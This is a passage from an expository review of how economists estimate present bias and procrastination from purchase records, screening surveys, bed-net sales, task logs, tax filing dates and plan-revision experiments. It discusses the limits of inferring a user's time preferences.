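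Something similar may have happened in a study of margarine purchases. Daljord and two co-authors had estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41 from household purchase records, assuming time-consistent preferences. Their exclusion restriction was that rival brands' prices don't affect how much shoppers enjoy the brand they buy, but help predict what it will cost to switch later. Taken literally, 0.41 a week means that next month hardly matters. Present bias could explain such a low estimate, but so could shoppers never thinking about next week's margarine prices. Abbring and colleagues, including Daljord, set out to estimate β and δ separately from these records. Daljord died in June 2020, and his co-authors released the paper without the results because they no longer had access to the data.

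They recommend building a study around preference reversals instead, as laboratory researchers do, or around people's willingness to restrict their own later choices. Ordinary logs contain the effects of reversals, but only as small inconsistencies between equations.

### Mammograms and a faulty proof

Before any of these results, Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, had tried to estimate β, δ and β̂ together. They studied whether American women aged 51 to 64 had mammograms, using a national survey that interviews people every two years. Their sample had 7,021 women who had never been diagnosed with cancer, and the women had been screened in 76 percent of the observations. In the model, a mammogram has an immediate downside, mostly discomfort and worry, and lowers the chance of dying or being in bad health two years later.

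One of Fang and Wang's exclusion restrictions used whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after age 70. This helps predict the daughter's health, and they assumed it doesn't affect how unpleasant a mammogram is. They estimated β at about 0.72 and β̂ at about 0.99, which implies that the women were clearly biased toward the present and almost completely unaware of it.

The restriction is open to doubt, because a woman whose mother died young may find screening more frightening than other women do, or may find it a relief. The deeper problem is a flawed proof. Fang and Wang's study, published in 2015, included a proof that the data can determine the three parameters "generically", meaning for almost all data sets that the model could produce. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on "Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting"*, showed that the proof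 doesn't work.

Fang and Wang had more equations than unknowns. They used a theorem from topology to argue that, for almost every conceivable data set, no parameter values solve all the equations. They then reasoned that since some true values must have produced the actual data, those values must be the only ones that fit. But data that the model can produce belong to the small set of exceptions that the theorem doesn't cover.

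Abbring and Daljord give a simple example of how this goes wrong. Suppose a model has two unknowns, a₁ and a₂, and predicts that three measurements will each equal their sum. Almost any three numbers will differ from each other, so no a₁ and a₂ fit them. But if the model is true, the measurements will agree. If all three are 5, a₁ and a₂ could be 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or any other pair that sums to 5. The data can't separate the two unknowns, even with three equations. Abbring and Daljord add that Fang and Wang never checked a condition that the theorem requires, though checking it would not have fixed the argument.

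None of this shows that 0.72 and 0.99 are wrong. Abbring and Daljord left open whether this kind of data can identify β, δ and β̂ when people may be partially naive. Their own method requires people to foresee their behavior correctly, so that the frequencies in the log match their expectations. A partially naive person acts on a forecast that is not in the log. In the later paper with Iskhakov, they thought Fang and Wang's model might be identified after all.

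Even then the precision would be poor. Fang and Wang tested their method on simulated data with a true β of 0.6. In samples of 12,500, about the size of their real one, the estimates averaged 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.16. If their estimate from the real data, 0.72, is about as noisy, it is less than two standard deviations below 1, the value that means no present bias.

### Asking people what they expect

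The most thorough attempt to solve these problems relied on extra data. Mahajan, Michel and Tarozzi (2025), in *Identification of Time-Inconsistent Models*, studied 566 households in rural Odisha, in eastern India, where malaria was common. In 2007 a microlender offered its clients insecticide-treated bed nets on credit. The nets had to be re-treated every six months. Under the standard contract, a double net cost 223 rupees, and each re-treatment cost another 18 rupees, paid in cash when the team visited. Under the other contract, a loan of 259 rupees covered the net and two re-treatments. A day's farm work paid about 50 rupees.

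Before the sale, interviewers asked how likely an adult was to catch malaria in the next year without a net, with an untreated net and with a treated one. Respondents answered by holding up between zero and ten fingers. Mahajan and colleagues used these beliefs as the exclusion restriction. The beliefs affect a net's future value but, they argue, not the payoff of buying one today. Using them also removes the need to assume that people know the true odds. The restriction would fail if fear of malaria spoiled people's enjoyment of the present.

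The interviewers also offered choices between 10 rupees in one month and up to 16 rupees in four months, and then the same choices with both dates three months later. A quarter of respondents were at least once impatient over the nearer dates but patient over the later ones. Mahajan and colleagues treated this as an imperfect signal that a household was time-inconsistent. The signal is useful only if it is related to a household's type and carries no other information about what the household will do.

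They used these ingredients to prove more than anyone had before about a population that mixes consistent, naive and sophisticated people. Each group's last choices give its βδ, much as in the three-period example. To identify the naive groups, they assumed that each group foresees its own behavior and calculated its δ separately for different situations. The assumption holds if the values of δ agree, but if they differ, the group is basing its early choices on a mistaken forecast of its own behavior.

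For consistent and sophisticated groups, the method yields exact values of β and δ. For naive groups it yields only bounds, because a naive person plans as if their future self will use δ, and the data have so far identified only the product βδ. Exact values require a further assumption, such as that naive people have the same δ as everyone else. For partially naive groups, the method gives only ranges for β, δ and β̂ unless δ is known from elsewhere. The method also gives the share of each type in the population but not the type of any particular household, which seriously limits its use for an assistant with one user.

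About half of the households bought a net. Mahajan and colleagues' preferred estimates assume a common δ and no partial naivete. In these estimates, 36 percent of households were consistent, 48 percent were naive and 16 percent were sophisticated. The six-month δ was close to 1. The present-bias parameter β was 0.06 for naive households and 0.16 for sophisticated ones, so a sophisticated household would value a saving of 100 rupees next season at 16 rupees today.

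The contract with prepaid re-treatments was meant to appeal to sophisticated households, who would expect to put off re-treating, but according to the estimates, naive households were slightly more likely to buy it. Sophisticated households made up between 8 and 9 percent of the buyers of either contract. With a β this low, sophisticated households may have cared too little about the later benefit to pay for it in any form. An assistant can't infer that a user is sophisticated from their choice of a plan that binds them.

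Buyers of the prepaid contract re-treated 92 percent of their nets after six months, compared with 36 percent for buyers of the standard contract. Households that cared more about re-treatment had more reason to prepay, and households with the standard contract needed to have 18 rupees on hand on the day of re-treatment, so the gap is not a measure of present bias.

### How firm the bed-net numbers are

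The shares of the three types are less informative than they look, because a single number, ψ, determines all three. Mahajan and colleagues borrowed this formula from genetics to keep the model manageable. The consistent share is ψ², the naive share 2ψ(1 − ψ) and the sophisticated share (1 − ψ)². With ψ at about 0.6, these are 36, 48 and 16 percent. Once the data put the consistent share at about a third, the formula fixed the other two. It also caps the naive share at one half, whatever the data.

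The survey question meant to help identify the types also barely distinguished them. The estimated share of time-consistent households was 36 percent among those who gave no inconsistent answers about money and 35 percent among those who did. Identifying the types therefore depends more on the model's other assumptions.

Changing those assumptions has large effects:

| Version of the model | δ (six months) | β, naive | β, sophisticated |
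|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Separate δ for consistent and biased households | 0.99 for both | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| No household characteristics or type differences in payoffs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Type read directly from survey answers and contract | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everyone consistent | 0.01 | – | – |

In the second row, naive households become the less biased group. This isn't surprising, because the standard errors in the preferred version are 0.06 and 0.07, too large to reliably distinguish the two values. The last two rows show again that β and δ can substitute for each other. If the model includes few or no biased households, δ must be very low to account for how many people turned down a net.

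Mahajan and colleagues use simulations to argue for the first row. When they simulated a population like the one they had estimated and fitted the model in which everyone is consistent, they got a discount factor that was much too low, as in the real data. When they instead fitted the three-type model to a simulated population of consistent people, they got imprecise estimates of β below 1, which they argue would tend to be larger than those from Odisha. This is decent evidence that some households are inconsistent, but weaker evidence for the specific figure of 0.06.

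### Why β comes out so low

Laboratory experiments with tedious tasks put β between 0.83 and 0.90 on average, according to a comparison by Mahajan and colleagues. A study of job search among low-wage American workers found 0.40, and a study of treatment for high blood pressure in rural Punjab found 0.37.

Part of the gap comes from averaging. Most other studies assume that everyone has the same β, so their estimates presumably reflect some people with no bias. Averaging over all the Odisha households, with the consistent ones counted as 1, gives 0.36 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.06 + 0.16 × 0.16, or about 0.41. A model with a single type wouldn't necessarily return this average, but 0.41 is much less unusual among field estimates, though still only half of what laboratories find.

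A more important reason is probably that β in such a model has to account for every refusal the rest of the model can't explain. How much is left unexplained depends on what people believe a net will do for them. About three quarters of respondents held up ten fingers for the risk without a net, or none for the risk with a treated one. A household might mean both answers literally and expect an episode of malaria to cost 855 rupees, the median for recent cases. If it feels the price of 223 rupees at once and still refuses, its β must be below 223/855, or 0.26. Respondents' own forecasts were higher, with a median of 2,330 rupees for a working man, which would put β below 0.10. But respondents may have held up ten fingers just to agree that malaria is a serious problem. If the household privately thinks the net will only halve the risk, which is roughly what medical trials have found, the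 two limits rise to 0.52 and 0.19.

The model also treats every rupee as equally valuable. For a family whose money has run out before the harvest, 200 rupees now may matter more than 800 rupees next year, but the model can only count this as present bias. Experiments that use tedious work instead of money avoid this problem.

Mahajan and colleagues also count the price of the net as a cost in the period of purchase, although households had up to a year to repay. They say that modeling the loan would make the estimated bias even stronger. But a household that feels the price only as it repays is like the gym user who feels the fee later. If it expected to gain, it would want the net however strong its bias, unless something about buying it was unpleasant on the day, such as taking on a debt or dealing with the lender. A very low β can explain the refusal only by making that small obstacle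 decisive, and the analyst might do better to find out what the obstacle was.

Mahajan and colleagues estimate that present bias cost the median household an additional 812 rupees in malaria expenses based on the households' stated beliefs, or 488 based on the medical trials. They also conclude that small subsidies would barely increase sales. Both conclusions depend on attributing the refusals to β. An assistant that accepted a β of 0.06 for its user would have grounds to discount almost any refusal to pay now for a later benefit, even when the user lacked the money or had good reason to doubt the product.

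## Inferring procrastination from when people finish tasks

A to-do list gives an assistant simpler data than a log of purchases or gym visits. Each task has a deadline, the user does it once, and the list shows on which day. But a person with no present bias may also finish just before a deadline, because they were waiting for an easier day. Most observers would still call it procrastination when someone pays every bill on the last possible evening, and some economists have concluded the same from similar records. Wasserman and Frakes (2020), in *Procrastination in the Workplace*, found that American patent examiners complete nearly half of their first reports immediately before a deadline, and attribute this to procrastination.

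### Waiting for an easier day

Suppose a user must file a form within three days. Filing takes an effort of 2 on a quarter of days, 6 on another quarter and 10 on the remaining half, and the user learns each morning how much effort filing would take that day. They have no present bias, and δ = 1.

A user who waits on the second day must file on the third, when the effort is 7 on average. So on the second day, the user files if the effort is 2 or 6 and waits if it is 10. On the first day, the expected effort from waiting is ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 6 + ½ × 7 = 5.5, so the user files only if the effort is 2. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open the option value of waiting. It shrinks as the deadline approaches, because fewer chances of an easy day remain. A user with many such forms files 25 percent on the first day, 50 percent of the rest on the second and all that remain on the third.

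A second user has a β of 0.5, and their hard days take an effort of 22 instead of 10. The average effort on the third day is 13, which present bias halves to 6.5, so on the second day this user also files if the effort is 2 or 6 and waits on a hard day. On the first day, waiting has an expected effort of 8.5, which present bias halves to 4.25, so they file if the effort is 2 and wait if it is 6.

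| User | Effort on easy, middling and hard days | Expected effort from waiting on day 1 | Weight it carries on day 1 | Completion rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent (β = 1) | 2, 6, 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 25%, 50%, 100% |
| Present-biased (β = 0.5) | 2, 6, 22 | 8.5 | 4.25 | 25%, 50%, 100% |

Whether the second user is naive or sophisticated makes no difference here, because a naive user correctly expects to file on the second day unless that day is hard.

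The two users have identical records but need different advice. If filing on the first day takes an effort of 6, an assistant that persuaded the consistent user to file that day would leave them worse off by 0.5 on average. Persuading the biased user to do the same would leave them better off by 2.5, judged by the long-run criterion.

### Any rising pattern fits any bias

Heidhues and Strack proved that this problem is general. In their model, a person can do a task once before a deadline and incurs a known penalty for missing it. Each day, a new payoff for doing the task, which may be positive or negative, is drawn from the same distribution. The person knows the distribution but sees only the current day's payoff. The analyst knows neither the distribution nor the payoffs, but does know the exact completion rate for each day, meaning the probability that someone who still has the task does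 it that day.

These assumptions help the analyst. If the distribution could change from day to day, the analyst could explain any record by supposing the task is easier on days when more people do it. Heidhues and Strack also rule out forgetting by assuming the person gets a reminder every morning.

They first showed that the completion rate can never fall as the deadline approaches, whatever the person's β, δ and β̂. A falling rate is therefore evidence against the model for one person, but it may mean little in a mixed group. If some people finish on the first of three days and everyone else on the third, the group's rate drops to zero on the second day even though each person fits the model. The number of people who finish each day can also fall while the completion rate rises, because fewer people still have the task.

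The main result is the converse. For any completion rates between 0 and 1 that never fall, and any β and δ, some distribution of daily payoffs makes a sophisticated person with those parameters behave exactly as observed. Another distribution does the same for a fully naive person, provided that their δ is below 1. So nothing about β, δ or β̂ can be inferred from the record. Fixing δ in advance doesn't help, nor does assuming that the person is time-consistent and estimating only δ. In richer choice models, exclusion restrictions can usually identify discount factors, if imprecisely, but a list of completion dates contains no variable to apply them to.

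In the three-day example, raising the cost of the hard days offset a lower β. The general proof is more difficult because changing one cost also changes the value of waiting on every earlier day. Each day, the person does the task if the payoff is above that day's cutoff. For a sophisticated person, Heidhues and Strack place the possible payoffs at these cutoffs, with one more at each end. The completion rates determine how likely each payoff must be. For example, if the rate rises from 25 to 50 percent between two days, a quarter of all draws must fall between those days' cutoffs. The payoffs must then satisfy a set of linear equations, which always has a solution.

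For a naive person, the method starts with a guess at the cutoffs and spreads the payoff probabilities between them to match the completion rates. It then calculates which cutoffs someone facing those payoffs would use. These usually differ from the guess, but raising the guessed cutoffs improves the payoffs, and better payoffs raise the calculated cutoffs. A theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski therefore guarantees that at least one guess matches the cutoffs calculated from it. Neither method works for a partially naive person, and the theorems don't cover that case.

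If the task is mandatory or the penalty is unknown, even knowing roughly how unpleasant the task is and how much that varies isn't enough to identify bias. A patient and consistent person makes the same decisions if every effort level is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number, so an analyst can match any average and variance without changing the predicted behavior. In the example, the biased user's effort averages 13. A consistent user whose effort is about −0.7, 10.3 or 21.2 (filing is mildly pleasant on easy days) has the same average, variance and completion rates. Any evidence of bias would have to come from finer features of the distribution, such as whether it is symmetric, and few analysts could defend an assumption about that for a tax form or a parking ticket.

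In the model, even a sophisticated person with a strong bias never wants an earlier deadline, because each day removed is one less chance of an easy day. So if a user turns down an earlier deadline, an assistant can't conclude that they are unbiased. A sophisticated person may want an earlier deadline for a task that starts to bring benefits as soon as it is done, such as repairing a heater, though Heidhues and Strack suspect that they would pay little to get one.

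### A parking fine and a wrong guess about costs

In one of Heidhues and Strack's examples, a driver must pay a parking fine within 30 days or suffer a loss of 5. The effort of paying it follows a log-normal distribution, so it is low on most days and very high on a few. A consistent driver has a median daily effort of about 2.7. A sophisticated driver with a β of 0.8 has a lower median, about 1.6, but the effort varies more. Their completion rates differ by less than half a percentage point on each of the 30 days, and on the last day both are about 73 percent. No driver gets enough parking fines for such a small difference to be detectable. Heidhues and Strack report that Heffetz, O'Donoghue and Schneider independently found the same problem in a model based on how New Yorkers pay parking tickets.

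In that example the analyst at least knows that the distribution is log-normal. The next example shows what can happen when the analyst assumes the wrong distribution. A consistent person has five days to do a task, and the payoff is uniformly distributed, so every value within a range is equally likely. The analyst has unlimited data, knows the mean and variance of the payoffs, knows that δ = 1, and gets only the shape of the distribution wrong.

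| Assumed distribution | Estimated β, if naive | Estimated β, if sophisticated | Shortfall in fit per 1,000 tasks, if naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Normal | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Logistic | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| Laplace | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Extreme value | 0.56 | 0.57 | 4.4 |

The last column gives the difference in log-likelihood, a standard measure of fit. A difference below about 2 is weak evidence. With 1,000 tasks, an analyst would notice that the extreme-value distribution fits badly, but it would take roughly 200,000 to notice a problem with the normal distribution. An analyst who tried only the four wrong distributions and kept the best would conclude that this person is naive with a β of 0.82.

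In this setting, the standard model of choice histories is equivalent to the logistic row. It assumes one extreme-value taste shock for doing the task and another for waiting. Only the difference between the shocks affects the choice, and that difference has a logistic distribution.

Longer records don't reliably improve the estimates. With 30 or 60 days instead of five, the estimates of β for the consistent person remain well below 1. In a variant where the person is naive with a β of 0.9, the estimates are too low and become less accurate as the number of days grows.

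### What a price would add

Heidhues and Strack show that the analyst can learn more by finding out, at the end of each day, the most a person would pay to be rid of the task, for example by having someone else file their tax return at once with no hassle. This price should rise quickly near the deadline if people are waiting in case an easier day comes, since they are running out of chances, but change more slowly if they are waiting because they are biased.

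The three-day form shows how this works. On the first evening the consistent user would pay up to 5.5 to be rid of it, and on the second evening up to 7. Suppose the analyst knows these prices and the completion rates, and assumes that δ = 1 and that the user is sophisticated. The first price must equal

5.5 = β × E + ½ × 7

where E is the contribution to tomorrow's expected effort from the days on which the user would file. The 7 doesn't need to be multiplied by β, because the user's bias on the second evening is already part of that price. It follows that βE = 2. The completion rates imply that the effort is below 5.5 on a quarter of days and between 5.5 and 7 on another quarter, so E is at most ¼ × 5.5 + ¼ × 7 = 3.125, and β is at least 0.64. The biased user would pay 4.25 and then 6.5. By the same reasoning, their β is between 0.37 and 0.94, provided that filing is never a pleasure. The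 prices thus separate two users whose completion dates were identical.

The bounds are often wide. In the five-day example with uniform payoffs, any β between 0.82 and 1.28 fits the prices, even if the analyst knows that δ = 1. That range excludes the estimates from the logistic, Laplace and extreme-value distributions, but it includes β = 1, so the analyst can't tell whether the person has any bias. With 20 days of prices, the bounds on β become tight if δ is known, but if δ is unknown, a β of 0.84 still fits the prices even though the person is perfectly consistent.

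The method requires that a dollar be worth the same to the person each day, and the person doesn't have to choose between payments at different dates. It therefore avoids the usual problem with money experiments. But an assistant would have to ask about the same chore 20 evenings in a row, and people might get tired of answering before they finish the chore.

### Tax returns in Boston

Economists often use tax filing as an example of procrastination, and *Procrastination in the Field* (Martinez, Meier and Sprenger, 2017) uses it to estimate β. The data cover 22,526 returns filed between 2005 and 2008 through Boston centers that offer free tax help to people on low incomes. The filers' average income was about $17,000 and their average refund was about $1,400, so most had good reason to file early. They filed 44 days before the deadline on average, but about 9 percent filed in the last seven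 days.

In the model, people bear the burden of filing on the day they file, and that burden varies with taste shocks. The refund arrives two weeks later by direct deposit or three weeks later by check. Martinez and colleagues first assumed that everyone is time-consistent and estimated a daily discount factor of 0.536, which would make a $1,400 refund in two weeks worth about 23 cents today. About 80 percent more people filed in the last week than the model predicted, even with such extreme impatience.

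They then assumed that filers are fully naive, set δ at 0.99999 a day and the average cost of filing at $3, and estimated β at 0.92. This version matches the rise in filing before the deadline much more closely, and most people would find a bias of that size believable.

The estimate of 0.92 has a standard error of 0.01, which understates its uncertainty. With a filing cost of $2 or $5 instead of $3, β is 0.98. With a cost of $10 it is 0.99, but it drops to 0.81 if the daily δ is 0.9999, an annual discount rate of about 4 percent. That last version fits much worse than the others, but all of them assume the same distribution of shocks. According to Heidhues and Strack, filing dates can identify β in such a model if the filers are naive, δ is known, and the shocks are logistic with a known variance. Without the assumption about the shocks, any β could fit the dates. After their critique began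 to circulate, Martinez and colleagues used its method to try other distributions, which is a useful check but can't cover every possible distribution.

Martinez and colleagues considered whether larger shocks could explain the delay without any bias. With shocks 60 times as large, a consistent and fairly patient filer roughly reproduces the observed pattern. They reject this explanation because it implies that, ten days before the deadline, such a person would file only if filing that day cost at least $210 less than average, which is implausible for people who earned about $9 an hour. This argument is reasonable, and the theorem allows it because it relies on outside knowledge of the costs. But it may underrate how much the costs vary. The centers had limited opening hours and sometimes long queues, and filers had to bring all their documents. Filing was close to impossible for someone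 whose employer hadn't yet sent a wage statement.

Two further pieces of evidence don't depend on filing dates alone. The first comes from 2008, when the government sent most taxpayers a stimulus payment of $300 to $1,200. The tax authority's website gave the false impression that the payment date depended on when people filed. Recipients filed about 1.9 days earlier than expected from previous years and from people who got no payment. The present-biased model had predicted 2.3 days, and the consistent model 0.3. The published version, *Procrastination in the Field* (2023), concludes that predictions of this kind are inaccurate without present bias. That seems too strong, because the 1.9-day estimate has a standard error of about 1 day and so doesn't rule out 0.3. The consistent model in this test was also the one in which a $1,400 refund is worth 23 cents. Its failure is evidence against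 extreme impatience, but a patient, consistent filer with a different distribution of costs might also have responded to the payment.

The other evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,114 filers at one center chose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. About a third were more impatient when the sooner payment was immediate than when it was six months away, and these people filed about 2.6 days later than the others. Being short of cash can't easily explain this result, because someone who took the immediate payment for that reason would also want the refund quickly and file early. But people made these choices on the day they filed, so late filers may have answered differently because of the time of year.

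Together, these results make it plausible that some of the filers are present-biased, but they don't establish that their β is 0.92. They also provide little evidence about who procrastinated. Martinez and colleagues describe 71 percent of those who filed in the last week as potential procrastinators, but this includes anyone who, according to the model, was even slightly overconfident that they would have filed by then. In the model, these last-week filers expected, on average, a 95.04 percent chance of having already filed, when the true chance was 94.85 percent.

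### What an assistant can learn from a task log

Other studies also link late work to separate measures of discounting. Zhang and Ma (2024), in *Temporal discounting predicts procrastination in the real world*, tracked people's progress through a long task, not just the day they finished, and found that those who discount future rewards more also procrastinate more. In *A neuro-computational account of procrastination behavior*, participants' laboratory choices about effort and reward predicted how long they took to return administrative forms from home. These correlations suggest that delay partly reflects how people weigh the future. But they don't separate β from δ, and because they compare different people, they can't show why a particular user is late.

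The user may be late for reasons unrelated to either parameter. Max Planck Society's *The science of procrastination* describes research by Sahiti Chebolu that classifies patterns of delay and looks for the cause of each. Some people misjudge how long a task will take, and those who never commit to a time may be waiting for the right conditions.

Real task logs are also messier than the model. In *How do people plan digitally*, Halder, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) studied 24,265 tasks that 957 new users entered in a daily planner app over six weeks. Of the tasks with a set time, users marked 77.6 percent complete later than they had intended. This doesn't necessarily show widespread procrastination, because the typical delay was one hour and the log records only when users ticked a box. They may have finished on time and ticked it later. Users left 32 percent of all tasks unticked without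 moving them to another day, but they may have done some of these.

Repeated postponement is no clearer a sign of bias. Users rescheduled 38 percent of tasks three times or more, and each additional postponement was associated with slightly higher odds that they would eventually complete the task. Halder and colleagues explain that people stop rescheduling tasks they have given up on. Some of the highest counts, in the hundreds, probably come from the app automatically moving recurring tasks forward. An assistant that treated every postponement as a lapse would therefore risk attributing these automatic changes to the user.

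An assistant can use a log like this to forecast when a user will finish a task. If a user has submitted 20 of 30 expense reports on the last day, the assistant can predict that the next one will probably arrive on the last day too, and keep that evening free. This prediction doesn't depend on whether the user is present-biased or waiting for a quiet afternoon.

To tell procrastination from waiting for an easier day, the assistant needs information about the days when the user did nothing. A calendar may help. If the user leaves a report untouched on three empty afternoons and then does it between meetings on the last day, they were probably not waiting for an easier day, unless the empty afternoons were hard for a reason the calendar doesn't show. The assistant could also ask each morning how much of a burden the task would be that day. An assistant that can do the task itself for a fee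 could learn from the fees the user accepts and refuses, which are close to the prices Heidhues and Strack discuss.

The planned times in the log are another source of evidence, because they record what the user intended beforehand. But Halder and colleagues suspect that users set these times more as aspirations than as predictions, and users have little reason to choose a time carefully when they can move the task without penalty.

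## Comparing what people plan with what they later choose

Planned times would be better evidence if people had a reason to choose them carefully. In a revision experiment, people choose in advance and then choose again from the same options when the time comes. Usually the experimenter tells them at the start that a random draw will determine which choice takes effect, so they have a reason to answer honestly both times. Some experimenters instead let people believe the advance choice is final, then surprise them with a chance to change it.

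### Why two choices seem to be enough

Suppose a user has to do a fixed amount of tedious work and can split it between this Wednesday and the next. The burden on each day grows with the square of the amount they do that day, and δ = 1. On Monday, both Wednesdays are in the future, so β cancels and the user plans to split the work equally. On Wednesday, next week's work counts only β times as much as today's, so the user does a share x today, where x = β(1 − x). If they do 45 percent instead of half, β is 0.45/0.55, or 0.82.

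This calculation seems to avoid most of the problems with choice histories and task logs. It doesn't require a variable that affects only the future. It also works equally well for naive and sophisticated users, because neither choice depends on how they expect to behave later.

In the best-known example, Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked employees to choose between healthy snacks, such as fruit, and junk food, for delivery a week later. About 50 percent of the choices were healthy. When the week was up, the researchers unexpectedly let people choose again, and only about 20 percent were healthy. Far more people switched to unhealthy snacks than to healthy ones.

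Read and van Leeuwen, who were mainly interested in hunger, found that people's appetite when they chose in advance affected what they ordered for the following week, although it had no bearing on how hungry they would be then. An assistant that asks about next week's meals just before lunch may therefore get different answers from one that asks just after.

### Tedious work and grocery deliveries

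Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger designed an experiment to measure β for each participant in *Working over Time* (2015). They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of deliberately dull work, transcribing blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3, and in week 2 they divided them again. They did this at five exchange rates, at which putting off one task meant doing between half a task and one and a half tasks the following week. The responses to these rates let the researchers estimate how fast the burden of work grows.

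The design removes several other reasons for delay. Participants who finished everything received a single $100 bonus in week 7, so they couldn't get paid sooner by working sooner. Every week, they also had to do ten tasks of each kind before making any choices, so they always had to log in and had a fresh memory of how dull the work was.

Participants assigned about 9 percent more tasks to the earlier date when they chose in advance than when they chose on that date. The estimated β for work was 0.89. The same people also divided sums of money between dates, and Augenblick and colleagues found almost no present bias in those choices. One would expect this difference if people can borrow and save money but can't do the same with tasks such as Tetris.

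Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2020) used the method outside the laboratory in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*. Grocery stores in low-income neighborhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles offered free home delivery to 389 customers, who didn't know they were in an experiment. Each customer filled a $10 basket from a list of 20 foods, half fruit and vegetables and half sweets and salty snacks. A week later, the person who delivered the basket offered to exchange up to four items for others from the list.

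When customers hadn't had the chance to rule out exchanges, 46 percent changed their basket at least once. Of the exchanges that altered the balance between produce and snacks, 86 percent reduced the share of produce. The average effect was small because most baskets stayed as they were. On average, a basket of ten items lost about 0.2 fruits or vegetables and gained about 60 calories.

In Chicago, only the produce was perishable, so customers might simply have been returning bruised fruit. In Los Angeles, Sadoff and colleagues therefore offered mostly perishable snacks, such as fresh pastries, and found the same pattern.

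Sadoff and colleagues also used the exchanges to study which choice to respect. Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves two foods unranked if a customer swaps one for the other. To judge the swaps, Sadoff and colleagues estimated what customers valued in food from the items each customer never exchanged. By this measure, half of the customers who made exchanges ended up worse off. The researchers estimated that holding only these people to their advance choices would leave at most 7 percent of all customers worse off, even by the preferences customers showed at the door, compared with about 30 percent if everyone were held to their advance choices. An assistant could use the same approach to decide whose plans to protect, but it would have to assume that a few characteristics, such as fat content, capture what a food is worth to someone.

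### When the person has changed

People may also reverse a choice because their circumstances have changed. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, showed that one more choice can help to detect this. He asked economics students at the University of British Columbia how much they would need in order to wait a week for $100. They answered in week 0 about money available immediately, again in week 0 about money available in week 4, and once more when week 4 arrived. These are three possible sets of answers:

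| Student | Week 0, for $100 now | Week 0, for $100 in week 4 | Week 4, for $100 now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | $108 | $102 | $108 |
| Short of cash in week 4 | $102 | $102 | $108 |
| Doubts at first that later payments will come | $108 | $102 | $102 |

An ordinary revision experiment collects only the data in the last two columns, where the present-biased student and the student who is short of cash look the same. The first column separates them, because the student who later runs short of cash gives no extra weight to the present in week 0. The student who distrusts the experimenter looks present-biased in week 0 but never reverses a choice.

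Of the 117 students in Halevy's main experiment, 56 were consistent between weeks 0 and 4. Of the 61 who weren't, 25 had given the same answer to both questions in week 0, like the student who runs short of cash. If one ignores differences of a dollar, that group makes up about half of the inconsistent students. Only 3 students showed the exact present-biased pattern. The reversals also had no clear direction. Of the 61 students, 37 had become more impatient, and a split that uneven could easily happen by chance. About half of those 37 had taken the immediate payment in every row of at least one list, which Halevy interprets as a possible sign that they needed cash.

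These results concern money, for which other experiments also find little present bias, so they don't show that reversals over work or food have the same causes. Halevy also had doubts about the work experiment, because participants made their advance choices in a laboratory and their later ones online. The advance choices also had only a 10 percent chance of taking effect, compared with 90 percent for the later ones, and he argued that this difference alone might produce reversals.

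### The same reversals without any bias

In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) showed that random changes in circumstances can push exchanges in a particular direction, which Sadoff and colleagues had reasoned shouldn't happen. Strack and Taubinsky reproduced Read and van Leeuwen's percentages with hypothetical people who have no present bias.

On 80 percent of days, the unhealthy snack is worth 1 more to such a person than the healthy one. On the other 20 percent, they have eaten too much and crave something light, so the unhealthy snack is worth 5 less. A week ahead, they don't know which kind of day it will be. The expected value of the unhealthy snack relative to the healthy one is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so they order the healthy one. On the day, they know how they feel, and 80 percent of the time they take the unhealthy snack.

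Suppose 38 percent of people are in this position, while the other 62 percent already know a week ahead how they will feel. The share who order the healthy snack in advance is 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2, or about 50 percent. On the day, 20 percent choose it. So about 30 percent of people switch to the unhealthy snack, and nobody switches the other way.

A present-biased person can make the same choices as someone in the 38 percent. Suppose the unhealthy snack gives 3 more units of pleasure than the healthy one on 80 percent of days and no more on the rest, but always reduces later health by 4. Suppose also that β = 0.5. In advance, β cancels and the unhealthy snack is worth 0.8 × 3 − 4 = −1.6, so the present-biased person also orders the healthy one. On the day, the unhealthy snack is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1 on 80 percent of days and −2 on the rest, so they choose it 80 percent of the time.

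An assistant that saw only these choices couldn't tell whether to hold the user to the healthy order. Doing so would make the present-biased person better off by 0.8 per snack on average, judged by the long-run criterion, and the consistent person worse off by 0.8. Halevy's extra question wouldn't help, because if the assistant offered them a snack to eat today, both would take the unhealthy one 80 percent of the time, just as they will next week.

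### What it takes to reject consistency

Strack and Taubinsky proved that this problem affects revision experiments in general. Their main theorem covers single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and get worse the farther they are, in either direction, from a person's favorite point. The share of work to do this week is an example, and any choice between two options also qualifies. If the analyst knows a person's full ranking in advance and exactly how often they hold each ranking on the day, the data contradict time consistency only when the person ranks some pair of options one way in advance and always ranks that pair the opposite way on the day.

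Suppose a user repeatedly plans to do half the work in a given week, then does less than half 99 times out of 100 and more than half once. A time-consistent person could still have made all of these choices. Strack and Taubinsky know of no revision experiment in which people reversed a choice every time.

The reason is that choices on the day show how often a person prefers an option but not how strongly. A person planning in advance takes both into account, so a rare but strong preference can outweigh a common but weak one. In the snack example, the bad days have to be more than 4 times as bad as the good days are good. If the person took the unhealthy snack on 99 percent of days, the factor would have to be more than 99. An analyst may well find that implausible, much as Martinez and colleagues found it implausible that the burden of filing a tax return could vary so much from day to day.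 But that judgment has to rest on knowledge of snacks or tax returns, because the choices are compatible with any factor.

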